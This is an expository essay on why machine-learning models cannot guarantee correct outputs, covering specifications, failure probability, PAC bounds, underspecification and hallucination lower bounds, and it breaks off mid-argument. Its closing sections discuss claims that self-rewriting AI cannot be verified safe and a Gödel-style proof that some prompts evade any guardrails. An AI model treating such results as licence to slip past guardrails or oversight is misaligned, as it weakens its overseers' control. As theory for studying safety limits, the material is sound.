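# Why machine-learning models cannot guarantee correct outputs, and which robustness metrics could measure the shortfall

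## What a correctness guarantee is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to narrow the gap. Trained models recognise images, transcribe speech, forecast the weather and help with medical diagnosis, often where no programmer could have written out the rules. They also make mistakes, sometimes on easy inputs, and nothing in training guarantees that the next output will be correct. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a US National Science Foundation meeting, states that the predictions of today's complex models carry no safety guarantees.

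A correctness guarantee is an argument that a program's outputs are right under stated assumptions. It requires a specification, which defines precisely which outputs are correct for which inputs. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al., 2025) describes a specification as usually consisting of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. Some programs can be specified in two lines, but nobody has a complete specification for most trained models.

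### A sorting program and a digit classifier

Sorting has a two-line specification. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter with proofs that a computer can check, requires that the output list be in ascending order and that it be a permutation of the input, meaning that it holds exactly the same items. The program takes the items one by one and inserts each at its proper place in a list that is already in order. The proof follows the same steps, showing that each insertion keeps the list in order and neither loses nor duplicates an item. Since the program starts with the empty list, which is in order, every list it builds is in order, whatever its length. The proof doesn't rely on testing, and the theorem covers even lists that nobody has ever sorted.

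Heavy use is a poor substitute for such a proof. TimSort is the default sorting routine in Java, Python and Android, and *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) describes how an attempt to formally verify it found a bug that crashes the program. Java's version could still fail in 2018 because it reserved room for 49 "runs" (stretches of ordered items waiting to be merged), and *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) constructed an input that needs 50.

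The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort*, in Princeton's copy, emphasizes to students that a proof is also only as good as its specification. If the specification for sorting doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input, a program that always returns an empty list is provably "correct".

A program that reads handwritten digits receives a scan and must return a number from 0 to 9. Nobody can write down which arrangements of grey pixels make a 7, so developers use labelled images instead. The standard set is MNIST, a collection from the 1990s with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels square. Engineers sum this up as "data is the new specification". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the obstacles to using learned components where lives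 depend on them.

A set of labelled examples specifies the correct output only for those examples. People who want to prove something about a neural network, the layered kind of model behind most current systems, therefore extend the specification slightly by requiring every image very close to a labelled one to receive the same label. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this "data as specification" and notes that every verification method built on it inherits its limits. The full set of images that count as handwritten digits has no exact definition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) finds the same gap in most applications, so small regions around the training examples have to stand in for the full set of inputs.

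Engineers can partially specify the correct behaviour of some trained models. The workshop report cites ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions between drones and other aircraft. Its inputs are measured quantities rather than pixels, so engineers can write rules that tie ranges of inputs to acceptable outputs, and software can check whether the networks follow them. These rules leave much of the networks' behaviour unspecified, but where they apply, they are as exact as the rules for sorting.

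### Failure probability

If the model will sometimes be wrong, it matters how often. Two ingredients go into the answer. One is the ground truth, the correct answer for an input, whether or not anyone has it to hand. The other is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the model meets in use. Write $N(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, $f(x)$ for the ground truth and $Op(x)$ for the probability that $x$ is the next input. The failure probability is then

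$$p_{\text{fail}}(N)=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\;Op(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of all possible inputs and the term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Each mistake counts in proportion to how often it comes up. An image that the model misreads and that makes up one input in a million adds a millionth to the total; a misread image that makes up one input in a hundred adds a whole percentage point. Bensalem and colleagues point out that this is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, so a learned component and a pressure valve can, on paper at least, share a unit. The definition treats successive inputs as independent, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) makes explicit. A camera that films the same smudged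 digit for thirty frames breaks that assumption.

Nobody can evaluate the sum directly, because there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images of MNIST's size with 256 shades of grey, and neither $f$ nor $Op$ exists as a formula. People can instead estimate the sum by drawing a sample and counting.

A digit classifier whose answers differ from the labels on 100 of the 10,000 MNIST test images scores 99% on those images. The score does not identify which future images the model will misread. Using it to estimate the probability of failure requires a margin for sampling error and the assumption, which *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) spells out, that the test images represent the operational profile.

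*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) offers some evidence of how well such a score predicts performance on new images of the same kind. The makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 and ran a version of LeNet-5, a classic digit-reading network, on both groups. It misread 0.82% of the released images and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. The second error rate is nearly a third higher, though the two margins of error just overlap.

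The same research shows how much the operational profile matters. High-school students wrote the first 5,001 of the usual test images, and 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the remaining 4,999, which are much cleaner and contribute little to the total error. Suppose that 90 of the example classifier's 100 mistakes are on the students' digits. Its error rate is then about 1.8% on the students' digits and 0.2% on the employees', so the overall 1% describes neither group. The same model would fail nearly twice as often as its score suggests if it read only handwriting like the students'. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating the performance of safety-relevant components, accounts for this by keeping a "conditional" guarantee for each situation and a "marginal" one that averages them according to how often each situation arises.

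Labels can also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and showed each flagged example they checked to five human workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. MNIST had the lowest error rate, with 15 bad labels in 10,000. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had 2,916 in 50,000. The effect on the example classifier is small. If those 15 are all the bad labels in MNIST, and each image has a true answer, the classifier really makes between 85 and 115 mistakes. On ImageNet, label errors could obscure the difference between two good models.

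### Where the errors come from

A failure probability splits into three parts. Let $N^*$ be the best model obtainable from the same architecture, that is, the same arrangement of layers with the best possible parameters, and let $p_{\text{Bayes}}$ be the lowest failure probability that any classifier whatever could reach. Then

$$p_{\text{fail}}(N)=\underbrace{p_{\text{fail}}(N)-p_{\text{fail}}(N^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{p_{\text{fail}}(N^*)-p_{\text{Bayes}}}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{p_{\text{Bayes}}}_{\text{irreducible error}}$$

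Estimation error arises when training does not find the network's best parameters. For example, if the training images include very few sevens with a bar through the stem, the model may misclassify barred sevens, even though the same network with different parameters would have classified them correctly.

Approximation error comes from the architecture. For example, a classifier might score each digit by adding up weighted pixel values, then pick the digit with the highest score. No choice of weights lets it detect a closed loop at every position in the frame, so it will make some mistakes no matter how many examples it is trained on.

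Irreducible error comes from inputs that have more than one possible right answer. Suppose that of all the people who produce a certain short slanted stroke, six in ten mean a 1 and four in ten mean a 7. The best possible classifier answers 1 and is wrong four times in ten. Strictly, the formula for failure probability excludes such cases, because it gives every image a single true answer $f(x)$; this third part of the error appears only when the same pixels can have different right answers. Two of the 15 MNIST images that Northcutt and colleagues list as label errors may be of this kind, since the workers reached no majority on them. Training cannot reduce this error, but a sharper scan or a view of the whole postcode might resolve the stroke, so Bensalem and colleagues assign this part to the planning and data-collection stages of a project.

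*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the textbook account, in which a richer family of models lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. It notes that statisticians call these errors "bias" and "variance", though *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) objects that the pairs are similar but not the same. How the example classifier's error splits into its parts is unknown, since a score of 99% is compatible with both a poor network on clean digits and an excellent network on digits that are partly illegible.

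### Correct, stable, usually correct

Guarantees about models come in two main kinds. A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, as with the sorting program. A statistical guarantee is a bound on the error rate, inferred from a sample, that holds with stated confidence:

$$P(\text{err}\le\varepsilon)>1-\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how often the model fails, while $\delta$ limits the chance that an unlucky sample produced a false bound. A guarantee that the model fails on at most 2% of images, with 95% confidence, has $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0.05$. Such a guarantee allows some failures and can miss rare ones altogether. The workshop report lists that weakness, along with the dependence on assumptions about the input distribution. It also lists two drawbacks of deterministic guarantees, which take a lot of computation for large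 systems and need assumptions about the environment.

A deterministic guarantee need not concern correctness, however. Software might prove that no change of up to two grey levels per pixel alters the classifier's answer to a given test image. The proof would be airtight, and the answer might still be wrong. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The answer is correct: $N(x)=f(x)$ for the image in hand.
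- The answer is stable: $N(x')=N(x)$ for every $x'$ within a stated distance of $x$.
- The answer is usually correct: $p_{\text{fail}}(N)\le\theta$ for some tolerable rate $\theta$.

In general, none of these implies either of the others. A classifier that returns 3 for every image is perfectly stable but wrong about nine times in ten. A correct answer may be unstable, since a search can often find an adversarial example, a copy of the image with a tiny change that flips the answer. A classifier that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about a particular envelope.

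A computer can check stability without knowing any right answers, because the ground truth $f$ does not appear in its formula. The textbook chapter *Safety* suggests that robustness may have drawn so much research because it is easy to state formally. It is also easy to describe stability as if it were correctness. Dolcetti and colleagues introduce robustness as a network's ability to maintain "its performance and correctness" under disturbance, but the test they describe is only that the output class stays the same. Stability also cannot hold for every input. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between its answers, as *Safety* observes, and inputs close to that boundary are necessarily unstable.

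### What to guarantee instead

Researchers cannot prove that a model is correct on every image, so they have proposed five substitutes. The first is a proof that small perturbations, changes to the input of limited size, leave the answer unchanged. The second is a bound on the failure probability over the operational profile. The third lets the model return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, or decline to answer when its confidence is too low. The fourth uses a separate program to check an individual output, where a proof is available for it, instead of the model. The fifth is a profile of several reliability measures in place of a single number.

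These proposals reflect a disagreement about safety itself, which Bensalem and colleagues describe as a "binary" view against a "probabilistic" one. On the binary view, engineers can map a system's capabilities and limits to find a definite safety boundary, then operate the system confidently inside it. On the probabilistic view, modern systems and their surroundings are too uncertain for an exact boundary, so safety has to be measured as a likelihood. Bensalem and colleagues favor the probabilistic view but grant that the binary one may hold for simpler, more predictable systems.

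He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, express the same distinction in formulas for robots and self-driving cars. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if scenario $x$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Deterministic safety requires $s(x)=0$ in every possible scenario. Probabilistic safety requires only that the average of $s(x)$, weighted by how likely each scenario is, stay below a threshold $\theta$. They cite thresholds from $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft. They call probabilistic safety equally reliable and far more feasible. It is more feasible, but "equally reliable" is generous, since even a flawless proof of the weaker claim allows some failures, and the proof holds only if the assumed distribution of scenarios matches the real one.

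For agents built on language models, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and calls yes-or-no certification of a whole system ill-defined, partly because these models do not behave deterministically. That reason looks weak, because one can still require every output the system might produce to be safe. The paper's other reason is harder to answer: sensors are noisy and capture only part of the system's surroundings, which keep changing, so a yes-or-no proof about a formal model of the world may not hold in the real world, whatever model the system uses.

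## Why finite data cannot determine the right answer

Any finite set of training examples is compatible with many different rules, which agree on all the examples and disagree elsewhere. A learner cannot tell from the examples alone which rule is true, so it has to choose on other grounds. More examples usually reduce a model's estimation error, but they do not remove this ambiguity. Flawless labels, unlimited computing power and a perfect training procedure would not remove it either, which is the strongest reason for attributing the shortfall to learning itself.

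### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes $2^3=8$ kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules for telling which bowls are tasty. Suppose a learner has tried every kind except the two that are both hot and bright, and none of the six was tasty. Those results eliminate 252 rules. The remaining four all fit the data perfectly, and each labels the two untried kinds differently, so every possible combination of labels is still open.

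The table shows how many mistakes two learners would make on the untried bowls under each surviving rule. The odourless bowl comes first in each pair.

| True labels | Learner predicts "not tasty, tasty" | Learner predicts "not tasty, not tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 1 | 0 |
| not tasty, tasty | 0 | 1 |
| tasty, not tasty | 2 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 2 |

Both columns contain one 0, two 1s and one 2. The other two possible predictions produce the same numbers in another order. Averaged over the four rules, every learner gets half of the untried bowls wrong. The same average holds for any number $u$ of untried inputs, because exactly half of the $2^u$ surviving rules contradict the learner's prediction at any given input.

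This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. For a finite set of inputs with two possible labels, it can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim U}\big[\text{err}_{\text{unseen}}(A,f)\big]=\tfrac12\quad\text{for every learning algorithm }A$$

where $U$ gives every possible labelling $f$ the same weight and $\text{err}_{\text{unseen}}$ is the share of inputs outside the training set that the trained model gets wrong. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, draws out a startling consequence. Cross-validation, a routine method, picks whichever candidate algorithm does best on held-back data. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the worst. Over all possible labellings, the perverse method wins as often as the sensible one, once each win counts in proportion to its size.

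The obvious weak point is $U$, which gives every labelling equal weight. This amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a coin flip, which would make learning impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the assumption unmotivated and reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent. Wolpert now describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs and says he isn't suggesting that real problems follow it.

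Averaging over labellings is useful because an average error of one half means that at least one labelling produces an error of one half or more. So every algorithm fails on some task, whatever the real distribution of tasks is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a textbook version in which the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a task on which its expected error over all inputs, seen and unseen, is at least a quarter, because at least half of the inputs are unseen and it is expected to get at least half of those wrong. Some other algorithm makes no errors on that same task.

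Learning succeeds in practice because learners start with an inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that does not come from the data. Suppose the oatmeal learner assumes that at most one of the three features affects the taste. Only eight of the 256 rules meet this assumption: "always tasty", "never tasty", and two for each feature. The six disliked bowls eliminate all of these except "never tasty", so the learner predicts that neither untried bowl will be tasty. Both predictions are right if the assumption holds, but both are wrong if oatmeal is tasty exactly when it is hot and bright, a rule that also fits the six bowls.

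The theorem therefore shows that any guarantee about unseen inputs depends on an assumption that the training examples alone cannot establish, not that learning is hopeless. For this reason, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies it as a limit of induction, along with David Hume's doubts about inferring the future from the past, and separately from undecidability results, which limit deduction.

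### Probably approximately correct learning

Learning theory makes the assumption explicit by giving the learner a set $H$ of hypotheses, or candidate rules, along with the examples. Any guarantee is relative to $H$. The standard form is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A set $H$ is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, needs only a finite number of examples $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ to return a hypothesis $h$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same number of examples must be enough for every distribution of inputs and every true rule in $H$. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution on which $h$ will later be judged.

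Deriving the required number of examples for a finite $H$ takes four steps. Let the algorithm return any hypothesis that fits all $m$ examples.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$.
2. It gets all $m$ independent examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
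3. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
4. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose each scanned digit is described by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a closed loop, and each hypothesis is a checklist for recognising a 7 that requires, forbids or ignores each feature. There are $3^{20}$ checklists, about 3.5 billion, so $\ln|H|\approx 21.97$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $(21.97+3.00)/0.02$, or 1,249 examples. This is small compared with the number of hypotheses because the bound depends only on the logarithm of $|H|$.

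As in any statistical guarantee, $\varepsilon$ allows for mistakes by the chosen checklist, and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample, for which the bound places no limit on the error. Cutting $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million raises the requirement only to 1,790 examples, but the checklist may still misclassify 2% of digits. Halving $\varepsilon$ instead roughly doubles the requirement, to 2,497. If either tolerance is set to zero, the requirement becomes infinite.

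Wolpert objects that bounds of this type hold the unknown truth fixed and average over training sets that might have been drawn, whereas a practitioner has one training set and doesn't know the truth. To draw a conclusion about unseen inputs from such a bound and the data in hand, one must make an assumption about which truths are likely. The objection belongs to an old dispute between schools of statistics and doesn't make the bound false. It does clarify that the 95% refers to the training procedure over many hypothetical samples, not to the one model it produced.

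PAC learning has two further limits for real networks. First, the derivation assumes that some checklist in $H$ is perfectly correct. Without that assumption, a weaker guarantee puts the error only within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error in $H$, so the approximation error remains. Second, the bound becomes useless when $H$ is large. A small network with 60,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take $2^{1{,}920{,}000}$ forms. The same tolerances would then require about 66.5 million examples, over a thousand times as many as MNIST provides for training. Networks of that size read digits well after training on far fewer examples. This is consistent with the bound, which gives a sufficient number rather than a necessary one, but it means that the bound doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

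### Equal scores, different models

A PAC guarantee also does not cover inputs from a different distribution, where the choice among equally good hypotheses starts to matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out test data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the parameters' random starting values.

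An epidemic is a simple example. In a standard model of infection, early case counts determine only the growth rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A disease with $\beta=0.3$ per day and $D=10$ days starts out growing at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta=0.7$ per day and $D=2$ days, so no one can distinguish them from early case counts alone. Yet, in the model, the first disease peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%.

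To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies shared the same data, architecture and training procedure, and differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

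The spread among copies is important because if the training data had simply favored the wrong rule, every copy should have learned it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. That fault was in the data, so retraining with another seed would not remove it. The ResNet copies are more like the learners in the oatmeal table, since the random seed determines which of several rules that fit the data equally well each copy learns. The size of the effect depends on how the images are altered. When the researchers changed the brightness of the images instead of pixelating them, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

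It also appears in models built for clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the greater variation. A hospital that chose one of these copies by its test score could not have known how well it would work with that camera type.

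### Language models and facts that appear once

Theorists have derived a lower bound on the rate of errors in language models. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts those probabilities to match a huge collection of documents and produces a "base model". A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model produces.

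*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) assumes ideal conditions, in which the world doesn't change and the training documents contain no false statements. It considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if, for all the statements it generates with the same probability, that probability matches their average probability in real text.

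The bound rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Remove one document at random from the training collection. The chance that its fact is now missing from the collection equals the share of documents whose fact appears only once. That share therefore estimates how often the next document, too, will contain a fact that the model has never seen. In outline, a calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for unseen statements. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With $n$ training documents, and with probability of at least 99%,

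$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

This form of the bound requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, given the training data.

The bound separates errors that are statistically unavoidable for a calibrated model from errors that aren't. If half of all lunch reports appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunch reports the model generates should be false. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent them, though models are known to do so. The bound also doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model could learn.

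Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general result by showing that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are random picks from the set $E$ of plausible errors. Any base model can take this test: count its answer as "valid" when it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, and as "error" otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be its error rate on the test (the letters stand for "is it valid"), $V$ the set of valid statements and $\kappa$ the calibration gap, which is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text. Then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

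$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\kappa$$

The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. The first is an erroneous statement above the threshold, which makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but which the model generates with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The second is a valid statement below the threshold. Apart from the gap $\kappa$, the total probability of statements below the threshold is the same under the model as in real text. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability there, because each receives no more than $1/|E|$, and errors account for the rest. So if a model misjudges 10% of the test, and the two correction terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates is wrong.

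Pretraining tends to make $\kappa$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\kappa$ equals the magnitude of the training loss's slope as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled by the same factor. If $\kappa$ were large, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, and training would normally make that change.

Because the inequality concerns errors in general, it also covers models that are too simple for their task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model treats them identically, even though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". On an even mix of the two prompts, it must therefore be wrong at least half the time. More data would not reduce this kind of error,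 which is called approximation error.

Facts seen once come back as a special case, now with questions and with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. If each question has at least $K_E$ possible wrong answers, then with probability of at least 99%

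$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{K_E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\kappa$$

Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 20% and there are a billion training examples, the second term is 0.55 percentage points and the third is 0.50, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a false birthday at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate, for the same numbers, is at most 20.0%, so the floor is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the floor drops to 7.7%. This lower floor is a weaker guarantee and doesn't mean that models trained on less data are more truthful.

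These results leave open whether a model could escape by giving up calibration, or whether a large enough collection of documents would rescue it. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's sets of assumptions, one of the subtracted terms grows with the collection, until the bound is empty. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, address both possibilities by measuring a model's innovation rate $\nu$, the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Suppose that there are at most $K$ true statements in all and $|U|$ unseen ones, and that each unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Then, with probability of at least $1-\delta$,

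$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \nu\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

The bound depends on neither calibration nor the size of the collection. If $K/|U|$ is one in 100,000 and $\delta=0.01$, the bracket equals 0.999, so a model that innovates 30% of the time hallucinates at least 29.97% of the time. The bound holds because each unseen statement has a chance of at most $K/|U|$ of being true, so on average at most that fraction of the new statements are true, and a large excess over the average is unlikely.

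The result is this stark partly because its assumptions are strong. A "fact" in this framework is a statement that the source of the documents could produce, and the model has no way to infer one fact from others. A model that correctly adds two numbers that no document has added before innovates without hallucinating, but the equal-likelihood assumption rules this out. Das and Srivastava also convert their bound back into one based on how many facts the training data miss, but the conversion divides by $K+1$. With a million facts and a fifth of the probability missing, the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees is at most two in ten million. In a small experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, and the rate of bad outputs closely followed the innovation rate. However, the human and AI judges were deciding whether a text could be a review, not whether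 it was true.

### Which models the bounds bind

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of their paper. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, as their inequality implies for any model that makes no errors. In Das and Srivastava's framework, a model can similarly avoid hallucinating by never producing a statement absent from its training data.

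The floors therefore apply more directly to base models than to finished products. After pretraining, developers use post-training to make the model's answers more useful and truthful. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training but less so afterwards, so the calibration assumption behind the floors no longer held. Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks still reward guessing.

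Broader impossibility claims are also conditional. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves that a model cannot keep four desirable properties at once when it combines conflicting internal evidence, but adds that this doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail. According to Karpowicz's summary of earlier work, Wu and colleagues showed that learning to avoid hallucination is statistically impossible from the training data alone, while Suzuki and colleagues showed that enough good data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. These results can both be true because they rest on different assumptions.

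Some errors that look like limits of learning also disappear with a better model. When Kalai and colleagues asked the large language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates written reasoning before its answer, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But further computation on the training documents will not recover a birthday that appears in none of them. A model can decline to give the date or look it up elsewhere.

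## Whether logic and complexity rule out verification

The limits above concern what a learner can find out from data. Some researchers also claim that nobody could verify a trained model, that is, prove that it has a desired property, even with its parameters fixed and the property fully specified.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a broad version of this claim about systems that can run any computation and rewrite their own code. According to the main theorem, no universal procedure for certifying that such systems are safe can be infallible, complete (it certifies every safe system) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time) all at once. The argument draws on theorems by Henry Rice, Kurt Gödel and Boris Trakhtenbrot. These theorems are correct, but whether they apply to something like a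 digit classifier needs a closer look.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that depends only on a program's outputs, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Never outputs 3" is one such property, and so are most safety requirements.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. Suppose we had a perfect checker for "never outputs 3" and wanted to know whether a program $M$ finishes on an input $w$. We could write a program $Q$ that ignores its own input, runs $M$ on $w$ and then outputs 3. $Q$ outputs 3 if $M$ finishes and outputs nothing if $M$ runs forever. Checking $Q$ would therefore tell us whether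 $M$ finishes on $w$. Since this would work for any program and input, it would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, yet the textbook proof for insertion sort is valid. The theorem also allows a sound checker, one that never approves anything false, as long as the checker may sometimes answer "don't know".

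The proof doesn't apply to an ordinary neural network, because it requires $Q$ to be able to run forever. A feedforward network, in which data pass once from input to output, does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. The digit classifier also has only finitely many possible inputs, so checking them one by one would take impractically long but would eventually finish.

Verification remains possible in principle even if the inputs can be any real numbers. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0,z)$. Each unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, returning 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether any input consistent with those states violates a property made up of linear inequalities. A network with $k$ ReLUs has at most $2^k$ combinations of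 states, so checking them all always finishes. However, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita anticipates the objection that real machines are finite, citing Melo and colleagues (2025), who propose restricting AI to finite designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita answers with Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Anyone can check whether a statement holds in one finite structure by going through the structure piece by piece, but there are infinitely many structures and no largest one.

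Gumbau Mezquita therefore concedes that a fixed, finite system can be verified in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. The remaining argument is that a system which rewrites itself could become any of infinitely many others, and no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next rewrite.

That is a limit on predicting arbitrary rewrites, but it doesn't affect a network whose parameters stay the same after training. Developers of a self-modifying system could also require a proof of safety for each new version before running it. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices because they reduce generality, speed or exactness. A digit classifier doesn't need to be able to turn into any possible program, so its users lose nothing by giving up that generality.

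Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from results such as Rice's theorem that limits on deduction "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That conclusion is too broad for a fixed system with a stated property. They warn in their survey that some impossibility theorems have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

### A Gödel-style argument about guardrails

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this idea to guardrails, the rules and filters that are supposed to stop a language model from answering forbidden requests. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The argument has three main premises:

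- A prompt is a string of text, which can be of any length.
- The operator's policy forbids infinitely many prompts.
- The guardrails act as a checker $C(T,p)$, a program that returns 1 only if the statement $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of it that the program can verify.

The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement $T$ for which

$$C(T,p)\neq 1\quad\text{for every proof }p$$

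Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* announced the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The proof adapts a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

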